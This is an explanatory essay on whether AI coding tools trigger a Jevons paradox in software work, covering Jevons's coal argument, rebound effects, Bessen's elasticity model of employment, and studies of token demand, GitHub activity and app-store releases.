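# The Jevons paradox and AI-accelerated software work: does cheaper output create more work?

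## What is the Jevons paradox, and what would it mean for software work?

The Jevons paradox occurs when people learn to use a resource more efficiently and end up using more of it in total. Efficiency makes each use cheaper, which can raise demand by enough to outweigh the saving. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described the effect for coal in 1865. In the past few years, programmers, executives and economists have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. AI tools have cut the cost of writing software, and optimists expect the lower price to lead to so many new projects that developers will have more work than before. Some expect the same in marketing, sales and other business functions. Whether they are right depends on how strongly demand responds to price and on what they mean by "more work".

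### Coal and steam engines

In the early 1860s Britain depended on coal, and its leaders worried about running out. A common reassurance was that better engines and furnaces would make the supply last longer. Jevons devoted a chapter of *The Coal Question* to arguing the opposite.

Jevons's main example is the blast furnace. The industry's coal consumption equals the number of furnaces multiplied by the coal each one burns. If furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and draw new capital into the trade, the price of pig iron falls, and buyers want more of it. Eventually, Jevons argued, the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improved ones save.

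He told the history of the steam engine the same way. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". The average engine of 1769 raised about 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal. James Watt's engine of 1776 raised 21.6 million, and the average Cornish engine of 1830 raised 43 million. Cheaper power made it worth draining flooded mines, pumping water up to towns and driving factory machinery. The steam plough also worked, but it was doubtful whether it cost any less than horses, and Jevons expected a better engine to make it cheaper. Steam ploughing was an example of latent demand, which is work that people would want done at a lower price but that is not worth its present cost.

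In the chapter's figures for Scottish iron, coal use per ton fell to less than a third of its former level and total coal use then rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. Greater efficiency cannot account for all of that growth, since Britain was industrialising fast and would have needed more iron anyway.

Jevons did not think the effect was universal. He exempted household coal, about a third of the total, where he expected most of the savings to last. He also conceded that a single industry might not always burn more coal after an improvement, but argued that its cheaper product would then raise coal use by stimulating other industries. He reached his argument about coal through a similar one about jobs, for which he gave no figures. New machinery, he wrote, throws people out of work "for the moment", until demand for the cheaper product widens employment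 again. His example was the seamstress, whose wages had often risen with the sewing machine.

Jevons's wider forecast did badly. Britain found other sources of energy before its coal ran out, and John Maynard Keynes called the coal argument "over-strained and exaggerated" in 1936, as *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts.

### Rebound and backfire

Economists returned to the idea after the oil crisis of the 1970s and defined a measure for it, the rebound effect, which is the share of an efficiency saving that extra demand cancels out. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A more efficient model would use 90 if nobody changed their habits. But because cooling is now cheaper, people use a little more of it, and consumption is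 91. The extra use cancels out one of the ten kilowatt-hours saved, a rebound of 10%.

Now suppose that they take back twelve. Consumption comes to 102, the rebound is 120%, and the efficient machine uses more electricity than the old one did. Economists call a rebound above 100% backfire, and backfire is the Jevons paradox. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, writes the definition as

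R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving).

In the first case, the formula gives 1 − 9/10, or 10%. In the second, the actual saving is −2, so the formula gives 1 + 2/10, or 120%.

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Demand is elastic above 1 and inelastic below it. If an engine becomes one percent more efficient, the fuel cost of each turn of its wheel falls by about one percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers want half a percent more turns, so coal use falls by about half a percent instead of one percent. Gillingham and colleagues derive the same 50% rebound from this elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, buyers want two percent more turns, so coal use rises. This arithmetic assumes full pass-through, meaning that the price falls by the whole cost saving.

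Backfire does not seem to be the usual result in energy, where researchers have studied the question most. Gillingham and colleagues put the direct rebound for driving and electricity mostly between 5 and 25%, and found little support for backfire overall. Their direct estimates cover only extra use of the service that became cheaper, over the short and medium run. Stern looked at whole economies, where savings also affect other spending and growth. Some recent economy-wide studies find a rebound of around 100%, but Stern considers the matter unsettled.

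Differences in unmet demand may explain part of the gap between Jevons and the modern household studies. Victorian industry had many further uses for cheap power, while the owner of a more efficient air conditioner soon reaches satiation, the point at which lower prices add little demand.

### How software gets made

Writing code is only one stage of software production. Someone first decides what a program should do. A developer then writes and tests the code, and colleagues review it for faults and for its fit with the rest of the system. After the company releases the program to users, someone has to keep it running and change it as needs change.

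A coding assistant is an AI tool that suggests code while a developer writes, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task over many steps with little supervision. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, September 2026) describes how agents can now analyse requirements, plan, write and modify code, run tests, judge the results and decide on the next step. People increasingly set the goals, limits and quality standards, and they remain responsible for the outcome.

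The stages of software work don't necessarily speed up together. If agents write code ten times as fast but people review it at the old pace, review becomes the bottleneck, the stage that limits output no matter how fast the others become. The price of finished software, which is what customers buy, then falls by much less than the price of code.

### The analogy with software

To carry the paradox over to AI, someone has to say what plays the part of coal. There are two serious candidates.

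| The resource (coal) | What becomes more efficient | The product (engine power) | What would confirm the paradox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer time | Fewer hours for each finished program | Finished software | More developer hours in total than there would have been without AI |
| Computing | Less computation for each AI task | AI tasks, coding among them | More computing in total than there would have been without the efficiency gain |

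Code is closer to the work a steam engine does than to the coal it burns, because code is what became cheaper to produce. A surge in code shows only that people use more of something when its price drops, and NPR's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) points out that this is not paradoxical for cheaper goods in general. The surprising result would be a rise in total developer hours even though each program needs fewer of them. Attributing that rise to AI would still require a comparison, because hiring also follows the wider economy.

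The analogy with developer time has a weak point, because even the better engines needed coal, while AI might not need developers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore adds a second condition alongside elastic demand, which is that human skills must remain necessary complements to the tasks that machines take over. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. A low value means that the two are needed together, as engines and coal were. If agents could do the whole job alone, software output could grow without limit while developer hours went to zero.

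### Four meanings of "more work"

"More work" can mean more output, more human hours, more jobs or more pay. People easily confuse these, but an invented example shows how differently they can change.

Ten developers each work 40 hours a week, and a new feature takes 40 hours, so the team finishes ten features a week. Coding agents cut the time for a feature to 20 hours. Features are now cheaper, and the company finds customers for fifteen a week, which takes 300 hours of work, down from 400. The company keeps six developers, who work 50 hours each for the same weekly salary, though it could have kept all ten on shorter weeks.

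Output has risen by 50%, while total human hours have fallen by 25% and jobs by 40%. The six people who stayed earn the same per week but 20% less per hour, because they work longer hours. They will correctly report that AI has given them more work, but there has been no Jevons paradox in developer time because total hours fell.

About 40% of American workers were in agriculture around 1900 and less than 2% are today, though each farmer produces far more food. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson told NPR that this happened because demand for food is inelastic, since people can only eat so much. He contrasted farmers with airline pilots. Jets let each pilot cover far more miles, flying became cheaper, and passengers flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots.

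Writers on software disagree about which case it will follow. Newport, in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*, describes two possible outcomes if one programmer can do the work of five. Companies could dismiss 80% of their programmers, or software could become so cheap that demand for programmers grows. For total programming hours to rise, output would have to grow more than fivefold. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, agrees with the optimists that there will be more software but expects fewer developers. Schmidt argues that companies run short of good ideas before they run short of developers, and that much of the new software will come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who never employed a developer and never will.

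### How the phrase entered the AI debate

Writers applied the idea to software before they used Jevons's name for it. In March 2023 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) quoted a passage by Paul Kedrosky and Eric Norlin, who argued that society had produced too little software for decades because of high costs, and that collapsing costs would release a wave of innovation. In April 2024 the marketing writer Seth Godin used Jevons's name in a post on Seth's Blog, *Jevons paradox is not surprising* (2024), where he wrote that demand for programmers goes up when AI learns to write code.

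On 8 July 2024, Willison posted that AI might lower the price of professional software and so massively increase demand for it, much as YouTube and TikTok had multiplied the kinds of film people make without putting film crews out of work. Twenty-five minutes later, in *Jevons paradox*, Willison (2024) linked to an encyclopedia entry on the related idea, which he had just learned about, apparently by accident. He offered as "one possibility" that demand for engineers could grow, because hiring an engineer is easier to justify if each one can deliver more value, and companies that never commissioned custom software might start.

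The phrase reached a much larger audience on 27 January 2025, when Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, applied it to the use of AI itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that it said matched OpenAI's o1 and that had reportedly cost a fraction as much to develop (Fortune, 2025). Technology shares fell sharply. Nadella responded on social media that the Jevons paradox had struck again and that, as AI became more efficient and accessible, "we will see its use skyrocket".

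Nadella was talking about demand for AI, not for engineers. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) compares coal to graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, and turns of the wheel to runs of an algorithm. More efficient models lead to more runs, but total chip use could rise or fall. Microsoft's return on tens of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure depended on which happened. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) expresses doubt that demand would respond strongly enough, and adds that low-cost rivals could reduce the big technology companies' profits.

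Either claim can be true without the other. If agents took over programming entirely, computing use might grow rapidly, as Nadella expected, while demand for engineers disappeared, contrary to what Willison hoped. Record chip sales are therefore poor evidence about developers' jobs.

In a December 2025 essay, Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, extended the phrase to knowledge work in general. In May 2026 GitLab, which sells tools to software teams, announced staff cuts and, in the same announcement, predicted that demand for software would expand as the cost of producing it collapsed. Willison (2026) shared the hope but advised taking it "with a big grain of salt", because GitLab's business depends on software engineering continuing to grow. GitLab's share price had halved in a year.

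## When does higher productivity create more jobs?

Demand for software could expand, as GitLab predicts, while the number of people writing it falls. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), when AI makes workers more productive, employment can rise if demand for their output grows at least as much as their productivity. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, expressed this rule as a short model and tested it on two centuries of American industrial data.

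### The basic condition

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, wrote the model for cloth, but it works the same way for software. Let L be the number of developers, A the amount each one produces and w the wage. Suppose that wages are the only cost and that competition pushes the price down to cost. The price of a unit of software is then

p = w/A.

If a developer earns $2,000 a week and finishes two features a week, each feature costs $1,000 in wages. At three features a week, each costs about $667.

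Customers buy a quantity D(p), which depends on the price. The developers together produce A × L, and this has to equal what customers buy, so

L = D(p)/A.

In this equation, higher productivity A lowers the price, which raises demand D(p), but it also reduces the labour needed for each unit. The arithmetic is the same as for coal and the steam engine. If A rises by one percent, sales rise by about e percent, where e is the price elasticity of demand, while each unit takes one percent less labour. Employment therefore changes by about e − 1 percent, so it grows only if e is greater than 1.

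Because the price of software covers only wages, customers' total spending on software equals developers' total wages. At a fixed wage, jobs therefore grow only if the lower price leads customers to spend more money on software in total, not just to buy more of it.

Suppose 100 developers become 50% more productive and the elasticity is the same at every price. Employment becomes 100 × 1.5^(e−1).

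| Price elasticity of demand | Change in software output | Developers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | 82 |
| 1 | +50% | 100 |
| 2 | +125% | 150 |

Output grows in every row, so a boom in software is compatible with any of these outcomes for jobs.

A gain of 50% is plausible for some tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review in which AI usually raised productivity by 20 to 60% in controlled studies and by 15 to 30% in most workplace experiments. A much larger gain would change the size of the effect but not its direction. If developers became five times as productive, as in Newport's example, 100 jobs would become 45 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 500 at an elasticity of 2. Bessen wrote in a summary of the research that productivity growth influences the pace of the change in employment, while the elasticity determines whether employment rises or falls. People who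 expect AI to destroy or create jobs because it is improving quickly are leaving out demand.

The model has three simplifications. L measures both hours and jobs only if the working week stays the same length. The wage is fixed, whereas in a shortage of developers some of the extra demand would lead to higher pay instead of more hiring. All developers are alike, although Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, point out that a coding assistant also changes which roles and levels of seniority a company needs.

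### When the price falls by less than the cost

Bessen's condition assumes full pass-through from cost to price. Suppose instead that only a share t of the saving, measured in percentage terms, reaches the price. A one percent rise in productivity then cuts the price by t percent and raises sales by t × e percent, while the labour needed for each unit still falls by one percent. Employment rises only if t × e is greater than 1, which means that

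e > 1/t.

If half of the saving reaches customers, the elasticity has to exceed 2 for employment to grow. In the example above, with an elasticity of exactly 2, the price would fall by 18% instead of 33%. Output would rise by 50% instead of 125%, and employment would stay at 100 instead of growing to 150.

Pass-through is incomplete when a company uses a cost saving to widen its profit margin. A high margin doesn't by itself cause this, because a company that always charges twice its costs will still cut its price by a third when its costs fall by a third.

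Developers can also absorb the saving through higher wages. If their wages rise by half as much as their productivity, in percentage terms, then w/A falls by only about half as much as it would have at a fixed wage, and so does the price, even in a perfectly competitive market. The developers who remain earn more, but at any given elasticity there will be fewer of them than if wages had not risen.

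Many companies write software for their own use without pricing it. The same reasoning applies to them, with the cost of a project in place of a price. A manager who weighs that cost against the expected benefit takes the whole saving into account.

### When developers are only part of the cost

Software companies also pay for computers, managers, salespeople and offices. If developers account for 40% of the total cost, a one percent rise in their productivity reduces that cost by only 0.4%. The price therefore falls little, so demand has to be much more responsive to price to make up for the labour saved.

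Companies can soften this by changing how they make the product. When an hour of developer time accomplishes more, it becomes a better bargain than the other things a company buys, and the company may use it in their place. It might have its developers automate a report that office staff used to compile by hand. How far it can go depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between developers and the other inputs. With s for the developers' share of cost and full pass-through, employment rises if

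s·e + (1 − s)·σ > 1.

A one percent gain in productivity lowers the price by s percent, which raises sales by s·e percent. Developers also take over work from other inputs, which adds another (1 − s)·σ percent to their work. The number of developer jobs grows if the sum of these two terms exceeds the one percent of labour that the company saves on each unit.

With s = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, the condition becomes 0.4e + 0.3 > 1, so the elasticity must exceed 1.75 for higher productivity to create jobs. Demand with an elasticity of 1.5 is elastic, so higher productivity would create jobs in Bessen's basic model. Here, each 1% gain in productivity reduces jobs by about 0.1%. If only half of the cost saving reached the price, the threshold would double to 3.5.

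When σ equals 1, the threshold is the same as Bessen's, e > 1, whatever the developers' share of cost. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI-written code, assumes σ = 1. In its model, developers combine their labour with existing software packages, and labour receives a constant share of the cost, so total spending on developers rises whenever total spending on software does. This assumption is convenient for a model, but real software teams may not be that flexible. If a team needs a fixed amount of security review for every release, σ is closer to zero for that part of its work.

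All of this treats AI as something that makes a developer's hour more productive, which is a fair description of a coding assistant. A coding agent that completes whole tasks is more like a separate input that has become cheap. If developers and agents are the only two inputs, the usual theory of labour demand gives a different condition: cheaper agents raise the employment of developers only if

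e > σ,

where σ now measures how easily agents replace developers. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, cheaper agents create jobs for developers if σ is 0.5 and destroy them if σ is 3. So easy substitution helps developers when they are the input that has improved, and harms them when the improved input is the agent.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI workers compete with people for positions and companies' growth depends on the elasticity of demand for what they sell. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, more from reduced hiring than from dismissals. At elasticities of 4 and 8, it rose by 0.7 and 0.3 points. AI did about a third of the work in either case, but at the high elasticities the companies had grown enough to keep their human staff as well. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not forecasts,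 but they suggest that an elasticity a little above 1 does little to protect people's jobs once AI can fill the same positions.

In *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, Narayanan and Pace (2025) argue that discussions of the Jevons paradox confuse these two elasticities. They write that the paradox concerns price elasticity, but that the amount invested in AI makes more sense if investors expect AI to take over spending that now goes to human work, which depends on substitution. In their model, consumers choose between goods made by people and goods made by AI. As the AI goods get cheaper, their share of spending approaches 100% only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, and it shrinks if the elasticity is below 1. Narayanan and Pace assume that this elasticity rises as AI improves. If they are right, e > σ could hold for developers today and fail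 in a few years without any change in the demand for software.

### Two centuries of cloth, steel and cars

Bessen built the model to explain why the American cloth and steel industries, which had automated rapidly since the nineteenth century, added jobs for most of that time and then lost them. Mills that wove broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011. In the primary steel industry, the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period. Imports caused part of the decline, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

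During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, which on its own would have eliminated almost all the jobs. But Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which would have required more than three times as much labour, leaving aside trade and changes in working hours. Employment in the steel and car industries later rose and fell in the same way, with car employment peaking nearly a century after textile employment.

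Employment in textiles and steel rose in the nineteenth century and fell in the late twentieth, but productivity grew at similar rates in both periods, so the speed of automation doesn't explain the change. In the nineteenth century, productivity grew by about 3% a year in both industries, faster than in corn, oats or wheat, yet workers were moving out of farming and into the mills.

Rising incomes are a more serious rival explanation, since people spend a smaller share of their money on necessities as they get richer. Bessen replies that cotton cloth would then need to have been a luxury in the nineteenth century and a necessity in the twentieth, and that the theory doesn't explain the switch. Prices also changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, American output per person rose thirtyfold, while the inflation-adjusted price of cotton textiles fell by a factor of roughly a thousand.

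What changed, on Bessen's account, was the elasticity of demand.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In the early nineteenth century, the average adult owned one set of clothes, and much of the cloth was made slowly at home. When power looms lowered the price, people bought a second set and a third. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full wardrobes, and cheaper cloth went into curtains and upholstery. Demand had been met, so each further improvement in productivity saved more labour than new sales required.

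Bessen uses an 1844 example from the French engineer Jules Dupuit to explain why the pattern may be common. When stone gets cheaper, existing customers pay less, and other people start using it instead of brick or to pave roads. Every product has a range of uses, some worth much more than others. When the price is high, people buy the product only for its most valuable uses, so a price cut can multiply sales. Further cuts have less effect once the price is low, because people already buy the product for most of its uses.

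A hypothetical software market shows how this makes work rise and then fall. A group of businesses has 100 possible projects, worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $100,000. Developers charge $100 an hour, and a business commissions a project if it is worth more than it costs.

| Hours per project | Price per project | Projects commissioned | Elasticity at that price | Total developer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
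| 800 | $80,000 | 20 | 4 | 16,000 |
| 500 | $50,000 | 50 | 1 | 25,000 |
| 200 | $20,000 | 80 | 0.25 | 16,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | 90 | 0.11 | 9,000 |

As the time for a project falls from 800 hours to 500, total hours rise by more than half. When a project takes 200 hours, total hours are back where they started, although the businesses now have four times as many programs. Total hours keep falling as project time drops further. Bessen proved that for several common distributions of values, including the bell curve, demand is also elastic above some price and inelastic below it.

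The constant-elasticity formula is therefore reliable only for modest changes. A market with an elasticity of 4 today can still lose jobs if productivity rises so much that the price falls below the range where demand is elastic. The mills took more than a century to pass through that range. Bessen limited the argument about AI to the next ten or twenty years, partly because rapid cost cuts could satiate demand in markets that are elastic now, and partly because AI might eventually replace workers outright, in which case demand for the product would no longer help them.

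Bessen's model fits consumption closely, but he calls the historical elasticity estimates "very rough". The model's assumed distribution of values makes the elasticity fall as the price falls, whatever the data look like, which probably explains part of why the later estimates are so small. The underlying pattern doesn't depend on that assumption. Productivity in each industry grew at a more or less steady rate, while consumption per person grew faster than productivity at first and more slowly later. Employment followed the model's path for long periods, but departed visibly from it in the Great Depression and again when imports grew, after 1982 in steel and after 1995 in textiles.

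The model also leaves out entirely new products, which can create new demand. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) includes them. In its model, AI reduces the labour needed for existing products and makes more new ones worth attempting, but the new ones take time to develop. After 15 years in the main scenario, hired hours on products that existed before AI have fallen by 2.16% of the initial total, and later products, including the work of developing them, have added 2.42%. Total hired hours therefore rise by only about a quarter of a percent, while real wages rise by 4.41%.

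### How elastic is demand for software?

Nobody seems to have measured the price elasticity of demand for software as a whole. It would be hard to do because software has no standard unit, a program bought today does more than one bought ten years ago, and companies write much of their software for themselves without charging anyone. Schieferdecker considers it an open empirical question whether demand will grow proportionally more than costs fall, and says that productivity gains alone cannot settle it.

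Bessen expects demand to be elastic when people have large unmet needs for a technology and want it for different purposes. Software plausibly meets this criterion. Schieferdecker expects cheap development to release latent demand for programs that serve one person, one situation or a temporary need. Bessen also found that computer use went together with falling employment in manufacturing industries but not in other sectors, which is some evidence that markets outside manufacturing have more room to grow. But this correlation predates today's coding agents and covers sectors with very little in common. Schmidt argues instead that companies run out of good ideas before they run out of developers, which would mean their demand for software is already nearly satisfied.

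The nearest thing to a measurement comes from cloud computing, where customers rent computers by the hour. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a study of the electricity used by cryptocurrency mining, collects several estimates. A study of Amazon's early public cloud put the elasticity of demand at 1.2 for 2013. More recent studies mostly find inelastic demand. One reports averages between 0.629 and 0.942 for different groups of rented machines, with only one category of large customers slightly above 1. Another estimates about 0.5.

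These figures are a poor guide to demand for software. Most of the recent ones fall short of even Bessen's basic threshold, which would give developers reason to worry if the figures applied to software. But renting a computer is a cost of running a program, and a company can run one program on a thousand machines without hiring anyone to write another. The estimates are also little help in predicting the behavior of a restaurant that has never commissioned software and might start if it cost $500. Hull and Sattath caution that the studies cover rented machines, not computing in general.

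*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies demand for AI models themselves, using daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many models. Suppliers charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The paper compares companies selling the same open-source model, which removes most differences in quality. A seller whose price was 1% lower sold about 1.1% more tokens.

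Some of those customers would have come from other sellers of the same model, and OpenRouter's software also steers requests towards cheaper sellers. Neither adds to total use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that demand across the whole market is less elastic than the response to lower prices suggests, and that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter's data, also finds that demand is inelastic overall, with some evidence that total token use rose for a few very cheap, fast models because people found more uses for them.

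Short-run figures can leave out a lot, though. Narayanan and Pace point out that electricity's later uses far outgrew its original one, lighting, but often took many years to appear. Demirer and colleagues allow for a similar delay with AI, because companies need time to decide how to use it. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about a thousand in two years, and token use grew enormously. But the average price buyers paid per token hardly changed, because they kept switching to better models. Software customers might likewise use part of the saving to get better programs instead of more of them. That could still employ developers, but it would not show up in a count of programs.

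The effect of price is hard to isolate even with plentiful data. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how the number of tokens in a request responds to price, and gets elasticities from −0.12 to +0.19 depending on the method, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Over the same period, March to October 2026, the average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens to 118,000. Prices had fallen relative to quality, but the models had also become capable of harder tasks, and users tend to give complex work to the most capable models.

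### Time within a single job

Elasticity of substitution also matters within a job, where it measures how easily one task can replace another. In *The Directions of Technical Change*, Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks to produce as much as possible. Becoming better at one task increases the share of time spent on it only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is greater than 1. They call this the Jevons paradox for knowledge work.

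Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week, and each feature needs six hours of coding and two hours of review. Neither task can replace the other. The developer finishes five features a week, with 30 hours of coding and 10 of review. If coding becomes twice as fast, each feature takes five hours and the developer finishes eight a week, with 24 hours of coding and 16 of review. Output rises by 60%, even though the developer spends less time coding.

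The opposite happens when two tasks are close substitutes. For example, an employee might be able to deal with customers' requests either by answering them one at a time or by writing small programs that handle them automatically. If the employee gets better at programming, they will write more programs and answer fewer requests by hand, so programming will take up more of their week.

Koren and colleagues derive this result for a worker's own skill. A coding assistant that speeds up one task would have the same effect, but they model AI itself as a kind of coworker whose supervision takes up part of the worker's day. Because total time is fixed, the result describes how people divide their hours, not how many hours or jobs there are. A survey that finds developers writing less code and reviewing more is therefore not evidence of weak demand for software. The developer in the example above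 codes six hours less each week because every extra feature needs reviewing.

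## Do AI coding tools lead to more finished and used software?

The developer in the example above coded twice as fast but finished only 60% more features, because each feature still needed two hours of review. Two large studies found a similar gap in real software work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that developers who adopt the full range of AI tools record 180% more changes to code but publish only 30% more releases. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) finds that companies write much more code after adopting coding agents but complete only slightly more of their planned work. The Jevons argument depends on the size of this gap, because customers respond to the price of finished software, not of code.

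### From code to releases

GitHub is a website where developers store projects and work on them together, and it records each step. A developer writes lines of code in files and saves a group of related changes as a commit. The developer then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. From time to time the team packages the project as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

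Demirer, who was also lead author of the OpenRouter study, worked with a different team to combine this public record with Microsoft's confidential data on who uses its coding tools. Their sample has more than 100,000 developers and covers coding assistants, supervised agents that edit files and run tests while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work alone and then submit a pull request.

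Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study because comparing users with non-users would mislead. Developers tend to try new tools during busy spells, and by 2025 many apparent non-users had AI tools that left no public trace. The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and who opened a pull request at the same time of year, but one year earlier. For example, they would match someone who adopted an agent in June 2025 with a developer at work in June 2024. They measured how much each person's output changed from that person's own earlier average, and took the difference between the adopter's change and the match's change as the effect of the tool. The estimates below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

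| Stage | Assistant | Supervised agent | Autonomous agent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

The last column adds up effects from different groups of people. The assistant's users subscribed in 2022, and the agents' users started in 2025. The total for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves, so it misses any releases their work made possible.

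To check that they were not just measuring busy periods, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. They concluded that GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any computer, was associated with a 23% increase in commits. Docker may make developers more productive, but even if the whole increase were a statistical artefact, most of the 109% increase for supervised agents would remain.

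The percentages are still a poor guide to how much more code the whole group produced, because each developer counts equally. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output grows by 11%, from 101 to 112. This matters here because the least active quarter of supervised-agent users raised their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%.

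The gain in releases also varies widely by tool. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, but the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Demirer and colleagues suspect that Claude Code attracted better programmers, and their method can't separate the quality of the tool from that of its users.

Part of the drop between the top and bottom of the table may arise because agents tend to write longer code than a person would for the same purpose, which would inflate the counts of lines and files. Longer code doesn't explain the drop from commits to releases, or the similar pattern for assistants, whose users accept or reject each suggestion.

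### Why extra code stops helping

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. A pull request, for example, combines commits with the work of integrating and checking them. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

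θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its incoming material rises by one percent. σ is the elasticity of substitution between that material and human effort. Demirer and colleagues looked for the values that best reproduce the results for assistants, which speed up only the first stage, and arrived at a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25.

An elasticity of 0.25 means that a stage needs code and human effort in nearly fixed proportions, so more code can't make up for a shortage of reviewers. With these values, the predicted increases from the assistants' 228% more lines are about 55% for files, 30% for commits and 9% for releases, close to the measured 51%, 36% and 10%. Even if code became unlimited and free, the formula would cap the increase in files at 59%, and releases would still rise by only about 9%.

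When Demirer and colleagues applied the same formula to the supervised agents' gain in lines, it underpredicted files, commits and pull requests by roughly two-thirds. They infer that agents also help directly with the later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. A modest improvement close to the release can therefore matter more than a much larger one in coding, because fewer bottlenecks remain before the software reaches users.

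The estimate of 0.25 is rough, and Demirer and colleagues treat it as suggestive. It comes from fitting a curve to a few points and assumes that every stage works alike. It also holds human effort at each stage fixed, although a real team can move people from coding to review.

This estimate describes how code combines with the human effort that comes after it, so it shouldn't be put directly into the previous section's rule that cheaper agents create jobs for developers if the price elasticity of demand exceeds σ. Doing so would imply that demand needs an elasticity of only just over 0.25, which even a fairly saturated market might have. Within the coding stage, the same model treats an agent's code, once someone has reviewed it, as a perfect substitute for code that a developer wrote. A low σ therefore helps people who review, integrate and decide what to build much more than people whose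 job is mainly to write code.

### More apps but no more use

The extra activity is visible across GitHub as a whole. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed more than 5% of public commits. Monthly merged pull requests and new projects followed a steady growth trend from 2019 to 2024, then rose well above it from early 2025. Merged pull requests rose more than new projects, as the results for individual developers suggest they would.

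Demirer and colleagues collected data from four marketplaces up to spring 2026 to find out whether the software reached anyone. They left out apps from large platform owners such as Apple and Google, which often come preinstalled.

| Marketplace | New apps per month before | New apps per month by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 |
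| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after a long decline from over 120,000 | about 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 |
| SourceForge (desktop software) | no acceleration | no acceleration |

The timing fits the arrival of coding agents best on the Apple App Store. Chrome extensions had already begun to grow in number in 2024, perhaps because they are simple enough for earlier assistants to help build. The figures for Google's app store are noisier because Google removes many apps.

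Demirer and colleagues then added up the use each month's new apps got in their first three months. They measured use by user ratings on the Apple store and installations on Google Play and Chrome, and had no usage data for SourceForge. Between 2024 and 2025, total use was roughly flat on Apple and Google Play and fell on Chrome, where it had already been declining. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

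Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps have not noticeably benefited consumers. They found no new hits large enough to raise total use, and no large group of niche apps whose small audiences added up. Other researchers have found such a group among AI-written books. Demirer and colleagues also reject the idea that people moved to apps that suited them better, because a growing share of apps had hardly any users. That inference seems too strong, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share with an audience falls from 21% to 14%, the number with an audience still rises by a third. Some users could be better off with that wider choice even if total use stayed the same.

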